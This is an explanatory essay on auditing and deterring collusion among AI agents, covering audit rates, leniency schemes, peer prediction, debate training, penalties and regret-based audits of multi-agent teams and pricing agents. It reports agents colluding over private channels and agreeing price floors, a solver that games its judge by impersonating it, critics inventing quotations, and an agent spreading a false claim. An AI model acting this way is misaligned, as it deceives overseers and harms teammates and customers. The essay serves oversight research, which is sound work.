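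When audits rarely catch cheating, the penalty must be large to deter it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes how a customer can test a sample of a model's calculations to check that the supplier ran the model it promised. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the check has only a 3 in 161 chance of catching the smallest kind of cheating. The penalty would have to be about 54 times the gain from cheating if the customer audited every job, and 537 times if she audited one in ten. The paper presents these figures as illustrations, and cheating that saved the supplier a lot of computation might be easier to catch.

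The reviewing agent must also have a reason to find out whether a change is faulty. Suppose 20% of changes are faulty and the engineer audits 20% of approvals. An agent that approves everything unread earns an average of 7.6 points per change, while one that checks perfectly and rejects the faulty changes earns 8. If the time or tokens needed to check a change are worth more than the extra 0.4 points, the agent does better to approve everything unread. If they are worth one point, the engineer has to audit more than 25% of approvals to make checking worthwhile.

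Training responds to the penalties that actually occur, so an auditor who saves time by auditing less can't fully make up for it with a larger penalty. A 1% audit rate with a penalty of 1,200 points gives the same average penalty as a 20% rate with a penalty of 60. But if eight attempts at a task each approve a faulty change, there is a 92% chance that auditing at the 1% rate catches none of them, compared with 17% at the 20% rate. In most such groups at the 1% rate, the agent would be rewarded for approving and never penalised.

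*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how audit rates from 5% to 100% affected payments to groups of six agents. When audits were rarer, more rounds had no audit and the payments varied much more. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of being audited, about 74% of rounds have no audit. The experiment kept the agents' reports fixed, so it shows how unpredictable the payments become, but not how agents would learn from them.

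The engineer also should not let the reviewing agent decide where she looks. If she audits only the changes it calls risky, it can avoid audits by calling nothing risky. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in models that report which factors influenced their answers. When the auditor mainly checked the factors a model called important, the model could make a factor less likely to be checked by leaving it out. Setting aside 10% of the audits for checks that did not depend on the report made honest reporting more rewarding than leaving out every factor in almost every case, with the same total number of audits.

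### Leniency for the first to report

Competition authorities break up cartels by waiving the fine for the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck manufacturer MAN, which avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. A developer could try the same with agents by waiving the penalty for the first one that confesses to colluding.

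Suppose the testing and reviewing agents have let a faulty change through together, and each has its own score. The payoffs are as follows:

- If neither reports the fault, each gets 10 points. The engineer audits 10% of changes, and an audit costs each agent 60 points, so silence is worth an average of 4 to each.
- If only one agent reports, the other keeps its 10 points but loses 60, for a total of −50.
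- The first agent to report gives up its 10 points and pays no penalty. It receives either nothing or a reward of 5.
- If both report, each has an equal chance of being first, and the second gets −50.

The table shows the average points for an agent, depending on what its partner does:

| The agent's choice | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Stay silent | 4 | −50 |
| Report, with no reward | 0 | −25 |
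| Report, with a reward of 5 | 5 | −22.5 |

Without a reward, an agent that expects its partner to stay silent does better to stay silent too, so joint silence is an equilibrium. With a reward of 5, reporting is better whatever the partner does. In general, joint silence stops being an equilibrium when a lone reporter's payoff exceeds the value of silence, $b - aP$. At a 20% audit rate, silence is worth −2, so avoiding the penalty is enough to make reporting better, even without a reward.

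The calculation fails if the agents share a score. Together they get 8 points if they all stay silent and −45 if one of them reports and collects the reward. Leniency would therefore give the billing team no reason to report as long as its members train on a single team reward. The developers would have to give reports a separate score.

Rewarding agents for reporting collusion can also fail if they expect to work together again. Suppose a report ends their collusion for good, while silence lets it continue even after an audit. If there is a 90% chance of another job together each time, silence is worth an average of 40 points to each agent over the whole series. Silence is worth more than the one-off reward of 5 points whenever that chance is above 20%. Changing the agents' partners after each job would be easier than raising the reward above 40 points. The problem arises only for agents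 that take later jobs into account, for example because training scores them on several jobs combined.

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the system uses colluding agents' deposits to reward the agents that report them. The paper also considers how colluding agents could respond by demanding deposits from one another as proof of loyalty. In the example above, an agent that would forfeit 2 points to its partner by reporting would get only 3, so it would again do better by staying silent.

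Liu and colleagues report that their scheme disrupted collusion in simulations and with real robots, and that the system performed almost as well as one without collusion. But they assume that agents respond rationally to payoffs and that the system's manager is honest. They say the scheme needs no resource-intensive detection, but somebody still has to decide which reports are true.

Evidence from human cartels favours leniency for firms that confess, but it is not decisive. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) analysed 20 years of American cases and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Theory is more ambiguous. In Motta and Polo's (2003) model, firms can agree to confess as soon as an investigation opens and resume colluding when it ends, in which case leniency mainly reduces the penalty for being caught.

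Harrington (2012) shows that leniency can increase the number of cartels if penalties are low and handling confessions takes the authority's time away from other cases. Similarly, if checking reports left the shop's engineer time to audit only 5% of changes, silence would be worth 7 points and a reward of 5 would no longer be enough.

Leniency also works only if an agent knows it is colluding. A testing agent that has gradually learned to write lenient tests may have nothing to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule for pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, that avoids this problem by responding to prices instead of confessions. The rule guarantees the revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. If the guarantee persuades agents to compete from the start, nobody has to pay it.

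### Scoring reviewers against one another

Audits require somebody who can find out whether a change is faulty. When that is impossible or too expensive, a developer can compare reviewers' reports with one another using peer prediction, a method Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. It rewards each reviewer according to how well its report predicts another reviewer's. A reviewer that finds a real fault has reason to expect that another careful reviewer will find it too. In the original version, whoever sets the rewards must know in advance how the reviewers' observations are related.

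Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, need to know much less. They reward two reviewers for agreeing about the same item, but subtract the agreement to be expected anyway, which they estimate from other items:

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{agree on the same item}) - \Pr(\text{agree on different items})$$

Suppose 20% of changes are faulty, and two reviewers each judge 90% of changes correctly, with independent errors. When they review the same change, they agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Each calls a change faulty with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. When they review different changes, their verdicts therefore agree with probability $0.26^2 + 0.74^2 \approx 0.62$.

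| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Check and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Always approve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow an irrelevant 50-50 cue | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rewarding agreement alone would favour reviewers that approve everything, and the subtraction removes that advantage. But the two reviewers could both approve changes with even ticket numbers and reject the rest. They would earn more than twice the reward of honest reviewers without reading the code.

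If one reviewer follows the ticket numbers while the other is honest, the one following the numbers earns 0. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but once both reviewers follow the numbers, neither gains by being the only one to return to honesty. The scheme works only if reviewers do not coordinate on such cues. This is risky to assume for copies of one model, because they may make the same choice without communicating, as many of Anthropic's agents did when they named their branches.

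Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that when there are cues that take little effort to observe, no scheme that relies only on reviewers' reports can guarantee that honesty pays best, unless its designer already knows how the reviewers' observations are distributed. They recommend having a trusted person check some items, rewarding reviewers for agreeing with her on those, and paying a fixed amount for the rest.

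Adding peer prediction to these checks can make honesty harder to sustain. Suppose the engineer never makes mistakes and checks a share $t$ of the changes. If she scores reviewers against her own verdicts with the same formula, an honest reviewer earns about 0.26 on the changes she checks, and one that follows the cue earns 0. If she scores the remaining changes by peer prediction and the other reviewer follows the cue, honesty earns 0 on them and the cue earns 0.50. Honesty pays better only if

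$$0.26t > 0.50(1 - t)$$

so she has to check about two changes in three. If she pays a fixed amount for the remaining changes instead, nobody gains from the cue. If checking costs a reviewer 0.02 per change, she then has to check only about 8% of them. Gao and colleagues report that the simpler scheme worked well for three years in a large class where students graded one another.

Peer prediction is more useful where trusted checks are not available. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to written answers from language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, both before and after it reads another model's answer $A_s$. The second model's score is

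$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 10% to 40%, the score is $\log 4$. A misleading answer should help less in predicting what others will say.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that helped score the answers had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. Small experts may do well because they cannot solve the problems themselves and so depend more on the answer they read.

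The results varied widely by subject. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The method can also fail when deception is common. In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. The method held up better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Collusion is therefore a serious weakness, and the paper's proof of honesty covers only models that deceive alone.

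*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) also rewards agreement among several models that judge another model's answers, but does not retrain any of them. As the ticket-number example suggests, the developer could test any such scheme by adding an irrelevant but visible cue to each item and checking whether the judges start to follow it.

### Rewarding agents for finding each other's faults

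Developers can also give two agents opposed rewards, so that one gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, agents argue in front of a judge that may be less capable than they are. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One agent solved a mathematics problem and the other criticised the solution. A smaller model then judged eight times whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share $r$ of judgements in its favour, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

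Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments posing as the judge or a critic. Its score kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably the greater benefit, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

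The critic often admitted that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did so later, even though one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It complained about ambiguous wording and, when the judge was weaker, invented quotations. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words mostly prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues also found critics winning with spurious criticisms.

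A critic helps only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved judgements of code and logic problems only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal did help when they weakened the judge, but they were measuring the rebuttal's effect on training. Before using debate in the billing team, the developer should have the critic and the judge separately assess the same planted faults.

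In prover-verifier training, a related method, a prover tries to convince a less capable verifier, which learns to tell sound arguments from false ones. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving a problem from explaining the answer. One model explains the solver's answer faithfully, while another, called the sneaky translator, argues for a wrong one. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful model conveys the solver's answer and the verifier accepts proofs of correct answers and rejects the others. Training is meant to reach this equilibrium but may not.

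According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of training also made solutions easier for people to check in a short time, which would help the shop's engineer. But a coding agent rewarded for getting faults past the reviewer learns to hide them, so the developer should keep that agent out of the shop.

### What a penalty acts on

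All these schemes assume that rewards and penalties affect agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that penalties designed for humans will. An AI agent does not by default value money or freedom, so a fine or confinement may not deter it, and it may not care about its reputation. Giving it such interests could be dangerous, because an agent that valued its own money might put that money before its owner's interests, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown.

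*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that incentives can work on an agent without feelings. The agent only needs to act in ways that tend to achieve a goal, and a penalty can work by making that goal harder to reach. That seems right, but the penalty has to affect a goal the agent has. If the billing team's reviewing agent is only trying to finish today's job, a threat to replace it next month may have no effect.

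Training penalties avoid this problem because they change the model whether or not it cares about its score. The other penalties work differently:

| Penalty | What it acts on | When it fails |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lower training reward | the model's later behaviour, through its weights | training has ended, or nobody detects the misconduct |
| Lost permissions | what the agent can do | the agent finds another route, or a copy keeps the old permissions |
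| Worse reputation | whether others choose to use or trust the agent | the agent can cheaply take a new identity |

In a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues describe, simple pricing agents learned to keep prices high together. Adding a training penalty for charging more than the market average reduced the collusion, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it. The program applying the penalty could see every price. When detection is less reliable, agents may learn from the same kind of penalty to hide their misconduct.

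A language model working at the shop usually does not learn from its score, but it can still respond to a penalty it reads about if it expects somebody to enforce it. One of the agents that cheated in DeepMind's mathematics group had first refused, then decided that the warning about cheating was a bluff. This suggests that a believable threat can affect an agent during a job, but one agent's reasoning is weak evidence.

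Taking away an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do, even if it has no interest in keeping them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. It argues that sanctions should not depend on deterrence alone, because agents may not remember earlier sanctions and lose little socially from them. If software bugs cause an agent's errors, the rules quarantine it instead of punishing it immediately.

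Reputation may have more influence on the people who run an agent than on the agent itself. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can keep its reputation by working honestly or cheat once and start again. Suppose honest work earns $10 a day, and the agent has a chance to keep $200 of its customers' money. A new identity costs $20 and earns nothing for the $d$ days it takes to win customers' trust. Cheating then pays if

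$$200 > 10d + 20$$

If an agent needs 30 days to rebuild trust after cheating, cheating costs it $320, which is more than it gains. If it needs only 7 days, cheating costs it $90 and becomes profitable. A $120 deposit that the agent loses if it cheats raises that cost to $210, which makes honesty more profitable again. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive. A good reputation can increase the temptation to cheat, because customers entrust more money to the agent.

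Attaching an agent's record to its makers would make a new identity less useful. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that agents inherit a collective reputation from their creators, so a new copy cannot escape the old one's record. In the billing team, that would put pressure on the company that supplies the reviewing agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that language models learned from human text and so may also respond to disapproval from other agents, but that nobody knows whether disapproval changes their later conduct. It suggests testing this in simulations. In the billing team, the developer could have the testing agent object to a skipped test in half the runs, then compare how often the coding agent later asks to skip another test in each half.

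### False and excessive reports

Rewards for reporting also encourage false reports. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes involve misconduct, and a checking agent reports 9 of them. If it also wrongly reports 5% of the honest changes, the owner receives about 59 reports, and about 15% of them are true. If it wrongly reports 1% of the honest changes instead, the owner receives about 19 reports, and nearly half are true.

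Liu and colleagues require a deposit with each report, which the reporter forfeits if the report is judged invalid. The larger the deposit, the surer an agent must be to gain from reporting. Suppose the engineer accepts 90% of true reports and mistakenly accepts 10% of false ones, and each accepted report earns 5 points. Without a deposit, even a baseless accusation earns an average of half a point. With a deposit of 1 point, an agent gains on average only if it is at least about 8% sure, and with a deposit of 5 points, it must be at least 50% sure.

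A large deposit could therefore deter useful warnings. If the owner loses one point by reading a report and 50 by missing a fault, she should want to hear about any suspected fault with at least a 2% chance of being real. A deposit of about two-thirds of a point would set the threshold for reporting at that level. The developer should also not treat a report as malicious just because the engineer could not confirm it.

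Requiring evidence that a program can check would help more than requiring a large deposit. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment invented quotations because the judge sometimes believed them, but a program can quickly check whether a quoted line is in the file. In the billing team, a report should name the test, the time and the log entry. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may instead offer summaries or probabilities that are hard to verify, and that checking many false reports could overwhelm a system.

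An honest report can also come too late. An agent that can keep its gains from collusion and still collect the reward for reporting does best to collude first and report afterwards. Idowu and colleagues recommend larger rewards for earlier reports. They also warn that agents could take turns colluding and reporting. In the leniency example, a pair doing this would lose 45 points each time, but if the reported agent could escape its penalty by taking a new identity, the pair would gain points overall.

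A reporter may also fear retaliation. Liu and colleagues use ring signatures, which prove that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. In a team of four, the content of a report may still reveal who sent it, since only the testing agent is likely to know that a particular test failed before the reviewing agent saw the change. The engineer could instead give another agent the same files and ask it to reproduce the fault, so the evidence no longer identifies the testing agent.

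Reporting a fault should not be the easiest way to earn points. If the testing agent gets 5 points for reporting a deleted check but none for warning the coding agent beforehand, it gains by waiting for the deletion. The developer could give as many points for a warning that prevents a fault, provided the log shows that the fault was about to happen.

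## Looking for collusion in a team's results

The owner may never receive a report of collusion, because every agent that knows about it may gain from it. She can still look for its effects. If two agents work for themselves at the team's expense, the team should do worse than an honest one and the two agents should do better. To check this, a developer needs to know what an honest team would achieve, how far the real team falls short, and who gains from the difference.

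### Measuring the shortfall

Suppose three agents divide up three tickets, which are requests for changes to the billing software. Each agent claims one. The table shows how many points the team earns for each ticket, depending on which agent does it. An agent that claims a ticket another agent already has loses 5 points.

| | Refund fault | Invoice layout | Help page |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Agent A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
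| Agent B | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Agent C | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The team does best if C repairs the refund fault, A changes the invoices and B writes the help page, for a total of 21 points. But A and B could agree in private that A will take the refund fault and B the invoices, which leaves C with the help page. The team's total would then fall to 17, with A and B's combined points rising from 12 to 16 and C's falling from 9 to 1.

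Sharing out tickets like this is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP. Each agent controls some of the choices, each choice has a limited list of options, and the joint score is a sum of parts that each depend on some of the choices:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k} f_k(\mathbf{x}_{S_k})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the full set of choices and $S_k$ lists the choices that affect part $k$. The agents exchange messages to look for the best full set, $\mathbf{x}^\star$. The team's regret is $F(\mathbf{x}^\star) - F(\mathbf{x})$, which is 4 points when A and B collude.

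These problems have only one step, whereas a Dec-POMDP models a team over many steps. An auditor can therefore calculate what any other choice would have earned without running the team again. For the same reason, the audit can't detect collusion that builds up over time.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built an audit on this model. To find out who bears the loss, they calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice:

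$$\delta_i = \max_{x'_i} r_i(x'_i, \mathbf{x}_{-i}) - r_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own points and $\mathbf{x}_{-i}$ the other agents' choices. The coalition advantage is the average of $\delta_i$ outside the coalition minus the average inside it. When A and B collude, neither could do better by switching. C could claim the refund ticket too and earn 4 points instead of 1, so the coalition advantage is 3. In the honest allocation it is 0.

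This measure depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty for a duplicate claim were 8 points, C could gain nothing by switching, and the coalition advantage would be 0 even though A and B had taken C's best ticket. The auditor should therefore also compare the points each agent earns with the points it earned when A and B had less opportunity to collude.

### From a loss to a suspicion

Suppose the best possible joint score for a larger team is 100. A developer runs the same jobs with a public channel only, and then again with an added private channel between two of the agents. The average scores are:

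| | The pair | The other agents | Team | Regret |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Public channel only | 40 | 52 | 92 | 8 |
| Private channel added | 46 | 34 | 80 | 20 |

The team fell 8 points short before the pair could talk in private, so the private channel cannot explain that shortfall. It may be ordinary error, since agents that see only part of the situation will misjudge some jobs. It could also include collusion through public messages or habits from training, but these figures give no particular reason to think so.

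Adding the channel lowered the team's score by another 12 points. The pair gained 6 points while the other agents lost 18, as we would expect if the pair took the best tickets and left the others with work they do badly. The team's loss alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because the extra messages might have distracted the pair. The pair's gain makes that explanation less likely, since distraction should lower the pair's own score.

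An innocent explanation is still possible, because the pair may have stopped posting its decisions in public, leaving the others without information they needed. The developer can test this by having a program announce every claim to the whole team. If the others recover their 18 points, the missing information probably caused the loss. Collusion is more likely if the pair keeps its gain at their expense.

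The developer also needs enough jobs to distinguish a real gain from chance. If the change in the pair's score varies between jobs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average gain of 6 has a standard error of about 4.7 over 10 jobs and could easily be chance. Over 50 jobs, the standard error is 2.1 and chance is unlikely. The developer should choose the pair before looking at the results. A team of ten contains 45 pairs, and testing every pair for a gain at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if all the agents were honest.

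### Giving two agents a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison for 19 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In most of their experiments, all the agents in a team ran on the same model. The agents took turns sending messages, then chose their actions.

The audit has three kinds of task. In the first, agents representing software engineers claim tickets. The team earns points for finishing tickets, more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and duplicate claims. In the second, agents for hospital departments schedule patients while another agent moves supplies between hospitals. In the third, agents arrange meetings.

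In the control condition, all agents shared one public channel. In the "unprompted" condition, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel, but their instructions did not suggest that they collude. In the "prompted" condition, the pair had the private channel and an instruction to maximise its combined reward. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated each conversation for collusion from 0 to 5 on three differently worded questions, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

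| Compared with the control | Unprompted | Prompted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The evidence from the models' actions is too weak to support the claim in the paper's summary that most models show a propensity to collude when they have a private channel. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would do so about a third of the time. If the instruction to collude made no difference, 15 or more would show a rise only about 1% of the time, so the instruction probably affected what the agents did.

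A more careful test in the paper's appendix leads to the same conclusion. Without the instruction, the private channel raised the collusion rating by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The researchers then extended the test of GPT-4.1 mini from 10 to 50 versions of the task, and the private channel raised the advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because it showed a large rise in the first test, so the result needs repeating on new tasks.

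Even some of the higher ratings may not reflect collusion. The paper's examples of unprompted collusion include a private message in which an agent claims a task it is good at, suggests a suitable one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A good colleague might write the same message. One of the three rating scales also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the judge may have rated some conversations higher just because they were private.

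To check the judge, three people rated 36 of the conversations. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with theirs on whether collusion occurred, and correlations of 0.37 and 0.42 on two narrower questions about manipulating other agents.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. Adding a fourth condition, in which the pair has an extra channel that everyone can read, would help. The evidence that private messages matter is stronger for agents told to collude. In 40 versions of the ticket task, pairs of these agents had an average coalition advantage of 3.80. The average fell to 0.42 when a monitor posted their private plans on the public channel.

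### When talk and action disagree

Some agents planned to collude but mostly failed to do it, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In the ticket task, pairs running on the model Kimi K2 discussed how to favour themselves but gained little. Other agents might have been taking the tickets the pair wanted, so the researchers let the pair choose first. The pair still gained no significant advantage, although better choices were available.

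Kimi K2 pairs gained more when the researchers simply told them to maximise their joint reward than when the researchers told them to deceive and manipulate the others. The pairs given the second instruction may have used their messages to mislead colleagues rather than to decide who would take which ticket.

Persuasion sometimes backfired. When pairs claimed to be in charge or offered favours in return for help, both agents sometimes went after the same ticket. In the worst cases, their regret was more than two and a half times as high as without persuasion. Disguising bad advice as help lowered the pair's average regret in five of nine combinations of model and communication network, the same number as claiming authority, although the paper describes it as the most consistently effective tactic. Each average came from five runs, so neither tactic has strong support.

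In the meeting task, agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but the team's total score was less affected. An auditor who measured only how far the lie spread could have overestimated the damage.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating did not change when its agents had a private channel. They wrote short messages about which ticket they wanted and why. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agents wrote at greater length about one another's skills and costs, and their rating rose. The judge may partly have been responding to style. Across the 19 models, there was no reliable link between the change in rating and the change in coalition advantage (correlation −0.24, interval −0.63 to 0.24).

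An auditor who read only the messages might therefore accuse the Kimi K2 agents of harm they mostly failed to cause, and miss a pair that used a few innocuous words to divide the best tickets between themselves. Failed plans still deserve attention, because a more capable model might carry them out.

### Coalitions that leave the total unchanged

Some coalitions can help themselves without lowering the team's score. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favour themselves while keeping the team's total reward steady. Those that included the supply agent usually succeeded. The team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as an honest team's. Coalitions with the supply agent did no more damage even when they weren't told to protect the total.

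Other coalitions were instructed to sabotage the hospitals regardless of the harm to themselves. With the supply agent's help, they raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 but did worse themselves. A developer would therefore need to check the team's total to detect the saboteurs, and look for agents that gained to detect the first kind of coalition.

Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful at covertly favouring themselves. Their own regret was 0.20 to 0.32, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for coalitions that included the supply agent. In the billing team, the orchestrator has power similar to the supply agent's because it decides who does what, so the developer should start by checking pairs that include it.

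### Sellers that ought to compete

Most research on collusion between learning programs concerns markets. The benchmark for sellers who don't collude is the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices and customers favour cheaper sellers. The agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents read one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

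The price floors are clear evidence of collusion, and real firms that agreed on them would normally break competition law. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because honest competitors selling the same product would also end up matching, at close to the wholesale price of 10. Matching at 20 would suggest tacit collusion. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but published neither the prices nor the number of runs, so outsiders can't check.

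Researchers had seen tacit collusion in much simpler programs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how the programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly raised their prices again. Calvano and colleagues saw this as punishment that made undercutting unprofitable.

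Their programs needed about a million steps to learn this. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares that with the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, learning would take 114 years. The paper also shows that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn collusive pricing much faster.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 2020 experiment and confirmed the high prices but not the explanation. When they stopped the programs from learning further and paired programs from separate runs, coordination fell by 80%. Each program had learned habits that suited its particular partner, and prices had stayed high because neither program tried the price cuts that would have been profitable.

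*Learning to Charge More* (2025) also warns that tests for punishment can miss high prices that persist without it, so it is safer to start with the prices. New pairings can then help explain a suspicious result. In the billing team, the developer could replace one of two suspected agents with a copy that has none of its memories. If the pair's gain disappears, it probably depended on their shared history. If the gain remains, the model itself may tend to behave this way.

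### What language models do with prices

Language models can keep prices high without training in the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating.

Lee then tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. The agents could see the last 20 rounds of prices but could not send messages. The competitive price was 1.33, and the sellers would have earned most together at 2.05. To measure collusion, the paper uses an index based on profit:

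$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ their profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ their profit at the price that is best for them jointly. An index of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds:

| Model used by all four sellers | Average index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
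| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |

The GPT sellers show how incompetence can mislead an auditor. In most of their runs, prices drifted so high that the sellers lost customers and reduced their own profits. An auditor could mistake the high prices for a sign of a cartel, or the low profits for a sign of fierce competition. The sellers' written plans didn't calculate profit and only included a rule to stay close to their rivals. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stuck at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this as stable cooperation. An auditor who checked both price and profit would notice both problems.

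*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) draws a related distinction between genuine collusion and spurious collusion, in which high prices are a by-product of how programs explore and learn. Customers pay too much in either case, but better training might be enough to fix the spurious kind.

Here too, what the agents said did not match what they did. DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of their notes, the highest share of any model, but their sellers captured only 24% of the possible gain from colluding. In half their runs, prices settled near the competitive level, yet the agents still called the result tacit collusion.

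Copies of one model can also set the same price without any agreement. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. This tendency may explain some of the matching prices in Anthropic's pricing game. To test this, a developer could lower one seller's wholesale price from 10 to 8. A competitive seller should then undercut the others by charging just below 10. If it keeps matching them at 20, a shared first guess no longer explains the price.

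A seller may gain the most even when others raised the price. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the index was 0.73, far above the 0.24 in markets with only DeepSeek sellers. The Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, so the DeepSeek sellers won more customers and earned more. An agent in a team could also profit from its colleagues' collusion without taking part. A gain is therefore a reason to investigate an agent, but not proof that it colluded.

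Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index was 0.92 with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, but 0.02 with one seller from each company. After Lee corrected the main test for the number of comparisons, none of the seven mixtures differed clearly from the average of its component models. Lee used only one set of instructions and each company's cheapest model.

The information agents can see may matter as much as which model they use. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using a language model as a seller. Some agents saw a full record of everyone's prices and chose one price each round. They kept prices well above cost, even in a market where the cheapest seller took every customer. Other agents saw a summary of their own results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each possible price.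 Their prices fell close to cost.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history made the most difference, while the form of the agent's answer mattered little. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. A developer should still give agents the same information in an audit that they will have when deployed.

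### When nobody knows the honest result

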